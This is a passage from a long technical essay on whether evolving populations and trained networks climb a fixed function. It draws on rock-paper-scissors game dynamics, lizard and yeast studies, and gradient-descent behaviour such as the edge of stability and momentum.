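The last column is a problem for Fowler. The population never returns to an earlier state, and log(xyz) consistently ranks all the states it passes through, even though its endless swings between near-monopolies of rock, paper and scissors look like the best possible illustration of evolution without a destination. If having a strict Lyapunov function is what allows a process to have a goal, then this process may have one and the zero-sum game, in which the population moves in loops, may not. Raising b from a to 1.001a would be enough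 to turn the zero-sum game into this one.

The table describes populations in which all three types are present. If we include the edges of the triangle, no regime has a continuous strict Lyapunov function. A population of only rock and paper goes from nearly all rock to nearly all paper, so the function would have to be lower at the paper corner than at the rock corner. By the same argument, it would have to be lower at scissors than at paper, and lower at rock than at scissors, which is impossible. This round trip along the edges rules out such a function just as a cycle would, although it isn't a cycle, because the corners are rest points.

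### What the population has left to learn

The product xyz looks like a trick that happens to work for this game, but it is a case of something more general. The *relative entropy* of a mix q with respect to the present shares p is

I(q, p) = Σqᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The relative entropy I(q, p) is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if p lacks a type that q contains. When q is the equal mix of three types, I(q, p) is −(1/3)log(xyz) − log 3, which is about 0.07 at shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. So the population's relative entropy from the equal mix falls in the first regime, stays constant in the second and rises in the third.

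Baez (2012), in *Information Geometry (Part 11)*, explains the relative entropy I(q, p) as the information gained by replacing belief p with belief q. If you think a coin is fair and learn that it landed heads, you gain one bit. He treats the population's shares as a hypothesis about which types do best, so I(q, p) is how much the population has "left to learn" before it reaches q.

Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, prove when this amount can be relied on to fall. Under the replicator equation with q held constant,

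dI/dt = Σfᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ).

The right-hand side is the population's mean fitness minus the mean fitness of a small group of invaders who arrive in the proportions q. So relative entropy never rises, from any starting point, if and only if the invaders are on average at least as fit as the population in every state the population can be in. Baez and Pollard call a mix q with this property dominant. They credit the result to Marc Harper, and before him to Akin and to Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund.

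Dominance is a stronger condition than Maynard Smith's better-known evolutionary stability, which requires only that selection restore the population after small disturbances. Baez had equated the two in 2012, and the later paper separates them. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, the product of the shares, each raised to the power of that type's share in q, is a strict Lyapunov function near q exactly when q is evolutionarily stable. If q also contains every type, this holds throughout the interior. They add that a rest point can attract every path without being evolutionarily stable. So a population can converge to q even though its relative entropy from q sometimes rises.

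In rock-paper-scissors, invaders in the equal mix earn an average payoff of (a − b)/3. When a exceeds b, this is more than the mean payoff of any other population. When a equals b, invaders and residents both average zero, and relative entropy stays constant. The same happens in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that contains every type. Akin and Losert (1984) studied the dynamics of these games in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-sum games*. When b exceeds a, the invaders earn less than the residents, and no other mix is dominant either. This third case therefore has a strict Lyapunov function but no state that the population is learning its way towards.

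*Biology as Information Dynamics* (Baez, 2017) applies the game to Fowler's side-blotched lizards. The game has a steady state, but populations that start elsewhere do not converge to it, and in general "the population never stops learning new information". Baez means that the shares keep changing, and he measures the rate of learning by their speed in Shahshahani's geometry. This measure is reasonable, but in the zero-sum game the shares repeat the same cycle, so the population relearns the same information in the same order and the amount left to learn never falls.

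### Loops that last

Exact loops in this model require a = b. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem by E. C. Zeeman for the case where wins and losses differ from pair to pair. The population spirals in if the product of the three winnings exceeds the product of the three losses, and spirals out if it is smaller. It follows closed loops only if the products are equal, and nothing in biology would keep them equal.

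Even then, the loops depend on continuous time and an infinite population. Suppose that generations are separate and that a type with fitness f multiplies by e to the power f in each. With a = b = 1 and shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, xyz falls from 0.0300 to 0.0282 in one generation. It keeps falling, so the population spirals out. Random births and deaths in a finite population also make the closed loops drift towards the boundary, according to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008). *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) extends the point to a family of learning rules that includes the replicator equation. In games where the noiseless rule conserves a quantity like log(xyz), any noise makes that quantity's expected value grow without limit.

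If this were the whole story, exact cycles in rock-paper-scissors would be a mathematical curiosity and Fowler would have to look elsewhere. Mutation changes that. Mobilia lets every type turn into each of the others at a rate μ, which adds μ(1 − 3x) to the rate of change of x, and likewise for y and z. The effect on log(xyz) is to add

μ(1/x + 1/y + 1/z − 9),

which is zero at the equal mix and grows without limit as any type becomes rare. When b exceeds a, selection pushes the population outwards while mutation pulls it back, and the pull is strongest near the edges. Take a = 1, b = 1.225 and μ = 0.01. At shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, selection is slightly stronger, and log(xyz) falls at a rate of 0.002. At 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, mutation wins easily, and it rises at 0.16.

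Between the two, the population settles into a stable limit cycle. Mobilia shows that this cycle appears when μ drops below (b − a)/18, which is 0.0125 in this example. At μ = 0.01 the shares oscillate with a period of about 10. At μ = 0.02 the oscillations die away and the population settles at the equal mix. The cycle here doesn't depend on an exact coincidence of payoffs, and the population returns to it after a disturbance.

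Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, tried many other patterns of mutation, including a single pathway from rock to paper, or from paper to rock against the direction of selection. They found stable limit cycles in every case, even with arbitrarily rare mutation and a game arbitrarily close to zero-sum. For patterns that keep the equal mix as a rest point, and with a = 1, the critical mutation rate is (b − a)/(3n), where n is the number of pathways. With all six pathways, this is Mobilia's result. Toupo and Strogatz have not proved that every possible pattern allows a cycle, and they assume that adults rather than newborns mutate.

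Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the replicator equation alone has no limit cycles with three types, so a limit cycle there requires mutation. With four types, selection alone can produce one, and simulations also show chaos. Fowler's argument therefore applies to real cases, over ranges of payoffs and mutation rates. But these cases seem odd if a strict Lyapunov function marks the presence of a goal. When b exceeds a, the population has such a function without mutation, loses it when mutation is rare, and comes to rest at the equal mix when mutation is frequent.

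### Summing the payoffs both ways round

None of the three regimes has a potential function, not even the one that spirals in. Game theorists can test for this without using the dynamics. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) describes a *potential game* as one with a single function of all players' choices that changes, whenever one player switches, by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For three types in one population, the test is whether two sums are equal. The first adds rock's payoff against paper, paper's against scissors and scissors' against rock, which gives −3b. The second adds rock's payoff against scissors, scissors' against paper and paper's against rock, which gives 3a. Since a and b are both positive, the sums are never equal.

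To see why the sums matter, suppose two players take turns, each switching to whatever beats the other's current choice. Each switch turns a loss into a win, so the switching player gains a + b. After six switches, both players are back where they started. A shared function would have to be 6(a + b) higher than at the start even though both choices are the same, which is impossible. This increase is twice the difference between the two sums.

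The eigenvalues at the equal mix have an imaginary part proportional to a + b, so, as with the spiral, they are never real. This again means that no measure of distance, including Shahshahani's, makes the flow a gradient.

### A climbing part and a circling part

Candogan and colleagues also proved that any finite game is the sum of a potential game, a game they call *harmonic*, and payoffs that a player's own choice cannot affect. In a harmonic game, the gains and losses that players could make by switching one at a time add up to zero at every combination of choices. If two players both choose rock, each could gain a by switching to paper or lose b by switching to scissors. The total is 2(a − b), so rock-paper-scissors is harmonic only if it is zero-sum.

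For other values of a and b, the game is the sum of a harmonic part and a potential part. The harmonic part is zero-sum rock-paper-scissors played for a stake of (a + b)/2. In the potential part, both players get (a − b)/2 whenever their choices differ, which makes it a partnership game like the one between two alleles in the same body. Adding the two parts gives a winner (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2 = a and a loser −(a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2 = −b.

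Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, worked out what each part does under the replicator equation. In their setting, each player adjusts their own mix of choices. If two rock-paper-scissors players start with the same mix, their mixes stay the same as each other and follow the same path as our population. The potential part contributes a Shahshahani gradient, and when it is the only part, every path leads to an equilibrium.

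The harmonic part moves the state like an incompressible fluid. A patch of starting states may stretch and bend, but it keeps its volume in Shahshahani's geometry, so paths can't all converge on one place. The sum of the logarithms of all the shares also stays constant, which generalizes the conservation of xyz. Legacci and colleagues deduce that the motion is *Poincaré recurrent*: almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. In small games it returns exactly, while in larger ones it may always miss by a little. Recurrence rules out a continuous strict Lyapunov function just as a cycle does, because such a function would drop by some definite amount early on and could never again come close to its starting value.

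Harmonic games overlap with zero-sum games but are not the same class. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, showed that evolution in a zero-sum game is recurrent if and only if some equilibrium contains every type. Otherwise the types that belong to no equilibrium die out. Every harmonic game has an equilibrium that contains every type. Legacci and colleagues give harmonic games in which one player's gain is never the other's exact loss. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) extends recurrence to a much wider family of learning rules.

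The split explains the three regimes. The stake (a + b)/2 is always positive, so the population always circles, and the sign of a − b determines whether the potential part draws it inwards or pushes it outwards. The size of the potential part does not show which of these happens. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) proposes using this kind of size to measure how far selection has a direction, with a value of zero exactly for harmonic games. Comparing sizes cannot distinguish the game with a = 2, b = 1 from the game with a = 1, b = 2, because their harmonic parts are identical and their potential parts are equally large with opposite signs. In the first game, the population settles at the equal mix. In the second, the potential part alone would bring the population to rest at a corner, where only one type is left. The harmonic part allows that type to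 be invaded by the one that beats it, so the population keeps approaching corners without settling at any of them.

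## Side-blotched lizards and yeast: circular competition in real populations

In the previous section's equations the payoffs are given, so we can calculate whether a population circles, spirals or comes to rest. Biologists studying real populations have to estimate the payoffs, and they can follow a population's path only for the years they observe it. The animal they have watched longest for this purpose is the side-blotched lizard, *Uta stansburiana*, which Fowler cites as his example of evolution that runs in a loop.

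### Three kinds of male

Most side-blotched lizards in the hills of central California live for about a year. The males there have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different way of getting mates. Orange males have more testosterone and endurance than the others and control large territories with many females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow males hold no territory. They look like females, which have yellow throats when they are ready to mate, and they sneak onto other males' territories.

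Orange males beat blue ones by force. Yellow males do well against orange ones, whose territories are too large to watch, but badly against blue ones, who stay close to their mates. Curtis Lively told The New York Times (2026) that he and Barry Sinervo were puzzling over their data in a coffee shop when Sinervo jumped up and shouted that it was rock-paper-scissors.

They published the idea in *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996). They had studied a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in Merced County from 1990 to 1995, and from 1991 they mapped the home ranges of 62 to 127 males there each year. They credited each male with the females that lived only within his range, plus a share of those whose ranges overlapped with several males. They estimated how a male's total changed with each additional neighbour of a given colour. *An introduction to evolutionary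 game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) reproduces the pages with their estimates.

| Who beats whom | Effect of one more neighbour | Average number of such neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Orange beats blue (1992) | A blue male loses 0.11 females for each orange neighbour | 0.59 |
| Orange beats blue (1993) | An orange male gains 1.10 females for each blue neighbour | 0.09 |
| Yellow beats orange (1992) | A yellow male gains 0.23 females of his own and 0.54 shared ones for each orange neighbour | 0.46 |
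| Yellow beats orange (1995) | An orange male loses 0.55 shared females for each yellow neighbour | 2.25 |
| Blue beats yellow (during yellow's decline) | A blue male gains 0.25 shared females for each yellow neighbour | 0.63 |

The last column shows why the success of a colour depends on how common the others are. In 1993 an orange male gained more than one female from each blue neighbour, but blue males were so rare that the average gain was only about 0.1 females. In 1995 an orange male lost half as much to each yellow neighbour, but he had more than two of them, so the average loss was about 1.2 shared females.

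A male with many females on his territory is not necessarily the father of their young, so in 2000 Kelly Zamudio and Sinervo traced paternity using nine short stretches of DNA that vary between lizards. *Rock, paper, scissors, lizard* (Wells, 2000) reports that blue males fathered the most offspring in clutches with a single father, so their guarding kept most of the yellow males out. Orange males succeeded when they intruded on blue males' territories, but this left them vulnerable to yellow males that sneaked matings. Yellow males fathered by far the most offspring after their deaths, which suggests that their sperm survives unusually well inside the female. The paternity data support the circle that Sinervo and Lively had inferred from the map.

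### One turn, and then a longer record

Blue peaked in 1991, orange in 1992 and yellow in 1993 and 1994, and by 1995 blue was high again. This order is the one expected from the payoffs. Sinervo and Lively also put their field estimates into a model, which predicted oscillations.

But this is only one turn with some noise, so it could belong to any of the three regimes in the previous section. The difference is essential to Fowler's argument because only the closed loop returns to an earlier state.

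*Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) used much better data. It drew on annual counts from the original site for 1990 to 2013, and from three other outcrops that Sinervo's group had stocked in 1999 with the offspring of laboratory crosses. A different colour allele was the most common at the start on each of these three outcrops. In "Orange World", for example, 52 per cent of the colour alleles were orange, and in "Yellow World" 56 per cent were yellow.

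Like everyone else at the time, Friedman and colleagues assumed that there were three alleles, one for each colour. They used a version of the replicator equation with separate generations, in which an allele's share next year is its share this year multiplied by its fitness and divided by the mean fitness. They searched for the payoffs that made the observed changes most likely. Fitness in this model covers everything that affects how many sons survive to adulthood, whereas the earlier estimates covered only success in mating and siring.

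The competition was still circular, with yellow doing best against orange, blue against yellow, and orange against blue. However, each colour did even worse against itself than against the colour that beats it. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this may be because young males of a common colour survive less well, or because females prefer rare males.

In the symmetrical game of the previous section, this pattern would make b negative, because a loss would give a higher payoff than a tie. The formula for the eigenvalues still holds, but the inward pull becomes stronger and the turning slower. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, one turn near the equal mix would take about 44 units of time. Over that turn, the distance from the mix would shrink to about one fifty-thousandth of its starting value, too quickly for anyone to call the path a cycle.

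The fitted lizard game is not symmetrical, but it behaves similarly. In a model with constant weather and population density, the shares spiral in to about 38 per cent orange, 40 per cent blue and 22 per cent yellow. If they start near a corner of the triangle, with at least 10 per cent of each colour, they reach those values, to within measurable accuracy, in five to eight years. According to Friedman and colleagues, even the older estimates implied a gradual inward spiral with some noise rather than a closed loop.

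The real population keeps moving because conditions change. Friedman and colleagues let each payoff vary with the number of males and with the number of hours in the previous summer when the air was hotter than 37.4°C, the temperature the lizards prefer. With these two variables, the model reproduced the four- to five-year oscillations seen in the field. In many years the equilibrium moved to an edge of the triangle, where one colour would eventually disappear. They describe the population as chasing "an erratic moving target".

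Chance also affects the colour shares. The fitted model treats each year's shares as a random draw around the predicted ones. At the estimated noise level, the actual share of a colour predicted to make up 40 per cent of the population typically differs from that prediction by about 8 percentage points. Random shocks of that size can keep a population swinging around a mix that it would soon reach under selection alone.

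The cycles on the four outcrops synchronised within ten generations, although three of them had started far out of phase. Friedman and colleagues conclude that frequency-dependent selection drives the oscillations and that the climate synchronises them. The synchrony is consistent with each population moving toward the same shifting equilibrium, but it does not prove this, because a shared disturbance can also synchronise self-sustaining cycles.

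If the fitted model is right, the state includes the weather and the population density as well as the shares of the three colours, and the shares may return to earlier values while the weather does not. Under any one year's conditions, selection moves the shares toward a definite endpoint, which changes from year to year because the summers differ. Fowler would then have an example of a process whose endpoint keeps moving, rather than one that could never have had an endpoint.

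### Two variants instead of three

Researchers assumed three alleles in all this work. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) looked for them and found only two.

Corl and colleagues compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males from one population and found a single region that differed consistently between the colours. It lies next to the gene for the enzyme sepiapterin reductase (SPR), in DNA that controls how active the gene is. The enzyme helps to make orange pigments and a substance the body needs to produce dopamine, serotonin and adrenaline. A change in one gene could therefore alter both a male's colour and his behaviour, although the researchers have not yet traced the whole path from gene to behaviour.

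The region comes in two very different *haplotypes*, versions of a stretch of DNA that passes from parent to offspring as a block. Corl and colleagues call them O and B, and determined which ones each of the 89 males and 20 yellow males carried.

| Male | Two B | One of each | Two O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (44) | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Blue (45) | 9 | 33 | 3 |
| Yellow with a blue patch (10) | 2 | 8 | 0 |
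| Yellow all over (10) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Every orange male had two copies of O, and nearly every blue male had at least one B. The three blue males without a B may be errors in the field notes, since every blue male with a photograph on file carried one.

Surprisingly, 16 of the 20 yellow males carried a B, as blue males do, and their haplotypes did not form a separate branch in the family tree of the sequences. A search of the rest of the genome found no other gene for yellow. The four yellow males with two copies of O were smaller than the other males, and Corl and colleagues suspect that they were passing through a yellow phase as their colour developed. In 23 years of field records, 77 per cent of yellow males had a blue patch, so about 91 per cent of all yellow males probably carry a B.

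Corl and colleagues propose that blue and yellow males are mostly the same kind of lizard in different circumstances. A male with a B who wins a territory becomes blue and guards his mates, and one who fails becomes yellow and sneaks. Biologists call this *plasticity*, the ability of one genotype to produce different bodies or behaviour. Earlier fieldwork supports the idea, because it found that some yellow males turn permanently blue late in the season, usually when a territory becomes vacant.

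The finding is hard to reconcile with Sinervo and Lively's earlier estimate that 96 per cent of the variation in throat colour was heritable, on a scale from yellow through blue to orange. If most of the difference between blue and yellow comes from a male's circumstances, either that estimate is too high or relatives shared circumstances as well as genes.

Corl and colleagues then tested the two genetic models against 14 years of colour counts. If blue and yellow males share a haplotype, both should become more common when O declines, whereas three separate alleles would give weak negative correlations between all the colours. Blue and yellow did rise and fall together. The test statistics imply correlations of about +0.57 between blue and yellow and about −0.78 between blue and orange.

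This also fits poorly with the textbook picture. In a small symmetrical loop, each type peaks a third of a cycle after the previous one, and the correlation between any two types is −0.5. Blue and yellow males therefore should not peak together, but over these 14 years they tended to. The evidence is not overwhelming, because there are only 14 yearly data points and the probability of so strong a correlation by chance was about 3 per cent. Combined with the genotypes, it is still strong evidence against three alleles.

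### Which models settle and which cycle

Corl and colleagues next asked whether rock-paper-scissors competition among the males could keep two haplotypes in the population. In their simulations, males with two copies of O are orange, a certain proportion of the others become yellow, and the rest become blue. They took the values for each colour's success against the others from the earlier field studies.

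If too few males become yellow, O takes over almost completely, because nothing limits the orange males. Both haplotypes persist over a wide range of higher proportions. When a fixed 40 per cent of the males with a B become yellow each generation, the population settles. In another version, the proportion adjusts each generation to whatever would work best, but Corl and colleagues then shift it so that 30 per cent more individuals become blue. This version also uses territory maps instead of paternity data, and its population cycles every six generations.

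| Model | Variants inherited | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, constant conditions | Three | Swirls in to a steady mix within about 5 to 8 years |
| Friedman and colleagues, recorded weather and density | Three | Oscillates every 4 to 5 years around a moving equilibrium |
| Corl and colleagues, older genetics | Three | Cycles every 44 generations |
| Corl and colleagues, 40 per cent yellow | Two | Settles |
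| Corl and colleagues, adjusted proportion with a shift to blue | Two | Cycles every 6 generations |

In nature the cycle takes about five years and a generation is about one year, so the six-generation cycle is a much closer match than the 44-generation one. Corl and colleagues don't claim that this settles the matter. Only some versions with two haplotypes cycle at all, and Corl and colleagues note that the climate or selection on females could also play a part.

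Corl and colleagues' stronger result comes from simulating survival in finite populations, where a variant that becomes rare during a swing can disappear by chance. They ran each model 1,000 times for 1,000 generations. With a population of 100, the three-allele model lost an allele in 91 per cent of runs. The version with 40 per cent yellow lost one in only 3 per cent, and a version in which the proportion always adjusted to the best value never did. The colours have persisted for millions of years, although some populations have lost them, and three separate alleles would have had trouble lasting that long in small populations.

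Plasticity also helps explain how the game could have started. With three separate alleles, two must coexist before the third appears, but in a population of only rock and paper, paper replaces rock. If one genotype can already produce two kinds of male, a single mutation is enough to complete the circle.

### What becomes of the loop

The new genetics has a consequence that Corl and colleagues do not draw. It is an inference from their findings and a result in the section on two competing types: a continuous process whose state is a single number always has a potential function.

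Let p be the share of the B haplotype. If mating is random and p is the same in both sexes, a fraction (1 − p)² of males have two copies of O and are orange. The remaining males carry at least one B. Corl and colleagues estimate from the field data that 64 per cent of them become yellow and the rest blue. Given this estimate, p determines the shares of all three colours. At p = 0.4, 36 per cent of males are orange, 41 per cent yellow and 23 per cent blue.

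The population is therefore confined to a line in the triangle of possible mixes, from the orange corner to a point on the opposite side. It can move back and forth along the line but can't travel around a loop. If the proportion of yellow males depends on how many orange ones there are, the line bends but still has two ends. In continuous time, p then changes at a rate that depends only on p, so a potential function exists and cycles are impossible.

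The males still play rock-paper-scissors, but selection on the haplotypes is closer to a Hawk-Dove game. When O is common, yellow sneakers have many large orange territories to enter, and B spreads. When B is common, orange males have many blue males to steal from, and O spreads. Corl and colleagues found that either haplotype could invade when rare for many proportions of yellow males. An intransitive relation between three kinds of animal is therefore not enough to make selection on their genes cyclic.

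Some of the simulations with two haplotypes still cycle. This may happen because generations in these simulations are separate, which allows p to overshoot its equilibrium. If only p carries over from one generation to the next, the six-generation cycle must arise this way.

Overshooting on that scale takes strong selection, at least if fitness changes smoothly. Suppose two types are in balance at one half each. In every generation, the logarithm of the ratio between them changes by s times the distance of a type's share from one half, in the direction of the balance. Near the balance, each generation multiplies a small displacement by 1 − s/4. The population overshoots if s is above 4, but the swings die away unless s is above 8. At s = 8, a very rare type would leave about 55 times as many offspring per individual as the common one. The first cycle to appear as s increases alternates every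 generation, unlike a five-year wave. Weaker selection is enough if fitness changes abruptly near the balance, and a rule by which the males readjust completely in every generation could have that effect.

The other way to get a cycle is to have a larger state, and population density is an obvious candidate for the extra variable. Friedman and colleagues found that all the colours do worse in a dense population when orange is common. They also remarked, nine years before anyone knew that the lizards might be such a case, that games with two strategies in one population are unlikely to cycle without density regulation. If the haplotypes and the density affect each other, the state has at least two numbers and a loop is possible again. The two sexes might also differ in p, since selection acts differently on them. Other genes might influence how readily a male turns yellow, and a study with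 only 20 yellow males could easily have missed them. If instead the cause is a run of hot and cool summers, the colours may oscillate without the full state ever repeating.

Fowler's argument needs one of the loops, not just an oscillation. Nobody doubts that each lizard colour becomes more and then less common, but the best-known evidence for a cycle in nature now leaves open whether selection is going in a circle, overshooting, or following the weather. The inference also means only that three competing types don't guarantee a second dimension. It doesn't show that the real lizards have only one.

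The older statistical results need some care for the same reason. Friedman and colleagues inferred alleles from colours, and if there is no yellow allele, some of the differences they counted as genetic were caused by circumstances. Their record of how the colours changed, and how those changes related to the weather, still stands. But their payoffs assume that yellow sires have yellow sons, and the genetic evidence now suggests that most yellow sires do so only if the sons also fail to win a territory.

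### Yeast that lose to their ancestors

Researchers cannot revive lizards from 1991 to compete with those from 1995, but they routinely freeze microbes and thaw them many generations later to compete with their descendants. If every adaptive step moved a population up one fixed scale of fitness, a late descendant should beat both its immediate predecessor and its distant ancestors.

Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams reported an exception in *Relative fitness can decrease in evolving asexual populations of S. cerevisiae* (1983). They grew baker's yeast in vessels with a constant inflow of nutrients and a limited supply of glucose. New types repeatedly took over, each fitter than the type it replaced. But when Paquin and Adams let later types compete with much earlier ones, some of the later types lost.

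In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* (2020), Sean Buskirk, Alecia Rokes and Gregory Lang examined yeast populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations. In one population, a type from the middle of the experiment beat the ancestor, and a type from the end beat the one from the middle but lost to the ancestor. The three types form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, although they lived at different times.

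The cause was a virus inside the yeast cells. The ancestor carried a "killer virus", which lets its host release a toxin and makes the host immune to it. By the middle of the experiment the virus had lost the ability to make the toxin but still gave immunity. By the end the immunity was gone too. Meanwhile the yeast's own genes had acquired helpful mutations. The late type could therefore outgrow the middle type, which released no toxin, but the ancestor could poison the late type.

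These losses spread because many copies of the virus compete inside each cell and the defective copies had an advantage over the intact ones, not because the losses helped the yeast. Selection was therefore acting at two levels, on viruses within cells and on the cells themselves. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang found that nearly half of about 140 populations had acquired adaptive changes in both the yeast and the virus, so the conditions for circular competition were common even if complete circles were not.

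Competition among the three types is intransitive, so it fails Metz and colleagues' condition for an optimisation principle. But the yeast population didn't complete the cycle. By the time the late type appeared, the ancestor survived only in the freezer, and a virus that has lost its toxin gene is unlikely to get it back. To complete the cycle, someone would have to add enough of the ancestor back to the culture, because a few killer cells among many competitors release too little toxin to matter.

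The population's history therefore has a direction, and one could even use the loss of working virus to order some of its stages. But the experiment refutes the idea that this direction must be towards a type that would beat all its predecessors, since a process can move steadily away from its starting point through a series of improvements and still end with a type that the original could beat.

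### Bacteria in a flask and on a plate

Toxins also produce rock-paper-scissors competition among bacteria that live at the same time. Benjamin Kerr and colleagues used three strains of *Escherichia coli* in *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock-paper-scissors* (2002). One strain makes a toxin, another is sensitive to it, and the third is resistant. The toxin maker kills the sensitive strain. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin maker because making toxin slows growth, and the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth too.

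According to *Multi-strategy evolutionary games*, all three strains in the experiment coexist when they interact locally, but one takes over when they don't. In a shaken flask, the toxin reaches sensitive cells everywhere and kills them off before they can displace the resistant strain. The resistant strain then outgrows the toxin maker until it is the only one left.

On an undisturbed plate, each strain grows in patches and can invade only its neighbours. The patches shift across the surface as the strains displace one another, so the strains may take over a given spot in a repeating order while the totals for the whole plate change much less. The totals are no longer enough to predict what happens next, because two plates with equal numbers of each strain can have them arranged differently. The state has to include where the bacteria are, and a particular arrangement of patches may never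 recur even though the strains keep replacing one another in the same order at every spot.

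## Training a network on a single loss

An engineer training a neural network writes down the function to be minimized before training starts, whereas nobody knows in advance which function, if any, a population of lizards or yeast climbs. This function, the loss L, takes the network's weights and returns one number, such as the average error over a set of training examples. In single-loss training, L stays fixed and every update is meant to lower it.

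The basic method is *gradient descent*. The gradient ∇L is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. Each step replaces the weights w with

w − η∇L(w),

where the step size η, or learning rate, is a small positive number. If the steps become ever smaller and more frequent, the weights follow the flow dw/dt = −∇L. The loss then changes at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L · (dw/dt) = −|∇L|²,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. With two weights and slopes of 3 and 4, for example, the loss falls at a rate of 25.

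The loss is therefore a potential function, so cycles are impossible. The path can stop at a higher local minimum or a saddle point instead of the lowest point.

Nobody trains a network exactly this way. Steps have a finite size, each is usually computed from only a few examples, and the update rule usually modifies the gradient.

### Steps of finite size

If a single weight w has the loss ½λw², where λ is the curvature, the slope is λw, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With λ = 10 and η = 0.2, the multiplier is −1, and a weight that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The loss is 5 at both points. Gradient descent on a single fixed loss can therefore produce an exact cycle. With the same curvature and η = 0.15, the multiplier is −0.5, and the weight converges while changing sign at every step. At η = 0.25, the multiplier is −1.5 and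 the weight diverges.

If the curvature never exceeds K along a gradient descent step with learning rate η, the step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηK/2)|∇L|². This bound is positive whenever K is below 2/η and the gradient isn't zero. Textbook analyses assume that the curvature stays below 2/η throughout training.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that it usually doesn't. They computed each gradient from all the training examples, so there was no sampling noise, and tracked the *sharpness*, the curvature in the steepest direction. The sharpness tended to rise during training. In a small network with η = 0.01, it reached 2/η = 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. The swings grew until the loss shot up about 215 steps later. But training didn't diverge. The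 sharpness hovered around 200, and the loss kept falling over long stretches, though it sometimes rose briefly.

Smaller steps would avoid this but make training slower. In one standard image network, trained with almost infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228, so only a learning rate below 0.0009 would have kept it under the stability threshold throughout.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) later explained this in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, building on earlier work showing that the swings themselves reduce the sharpness. When the weights are a distance x from the middle of a swing, the gradient contains an extra term of ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness. Because x² is positive on both sides of the valley, this term doesn't cancel out, and every step also moves the weights slightly towards lower sharpness. Large swings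 push the weights back into a flatter region, where the swings shrink and the sharpness can rise again.

Cohen and colleagues then average out the swings. Their "central flow" moves down the loss but leaves out any part of the motion that would raise the sharpness above 2/η. They prove that the loss never rises along this flow and call the loss a valid "potential function". In the terms used here, the loss is a strict Lyapunov function rather than a potential function, because the flow no longer takes the steepest route down at the boundary.

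The actual loss exceeds the loss on the averaged path by 1/η times the mean squared size of the swings. In the sign-flip example, the average weight is 0, where the loss is 0, so the entire observed loss of 1/0.2 × 1 = 5 comes from the swings. At the edge of stability, then, the loss at the averaged weights falls steadily, but those aren't the weights the network currently has.

The derivation of the central flow is informal. In experiments on several kinds of network, the flow predicts the averaged path closely, but it becomes less accurate at large learning rates and after big spikes in the loss. It applies only to training that uses all the examples at every step. Work on the mathematics continues, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

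A simpler correction is available well below the threshold. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), finite steps approximately follow the gradient flow of L + (η/4)|∇L|², whose second term penalises steep places. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that this kind of step-size error agrees, to leading order in η, with three other measures of how far training is from being reversible in time. But no modified loss of this form can account for the sign-flip example, because a flow on a line can't cross a rest point. Cohen and colleagues found that the correction improves predictions slightly in the stable regime and fails at the edge of stability.

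### Momentum

Many training methods add *momentum*, which carries part of the previous step over into the next. In continuous time the weights then behave like a ball with friction:

dw/dt = v and dv/dt = −∇L − γv,

where v is the velocity and γ the friction. As with Fowler's ball under ordinary friction, the state has to include v. The loss changes at the rate ∇L · v, which is positive whenever the ball is coasting uphill. If we add the kinetic energy, ½|v|², the two terms containing the gradient cancel, and the total changes at the rate −γ|v|².

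Suppose the loss is ½w², γ = 0.2, and the weight starts from rest at w = 1. The loss drops from 0.5 to 0 as the weight reaches the bottom, then climbs to 0.27 on the far side. The loss plus kinetic energy falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.36 at the bottom and 0.27 on the far side.

This total is only a weak Lyapunov function, but it still rules out cycles because it falls over any stretch of time in which the weights move. An engineer who watched only the loss would see it rise and fall repeatedly and might wrongly conclude that no quantity was steadily falling.

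Finite steps also limit sharpness when training uses momentum. In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness of networks trained with ordinary momentum rose to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the fraction of the previous step carried over, and levelled off there. With β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the limit is 380, compared with 200 without momentum.

### Noise from minibatches

Computing the gradient over every example is slow, so engineers usually estimate it from a small random sample, called a *minibatch*. This method is *stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD. The estimate is right on average, but an individual step can increase the loss over the full set of examples.

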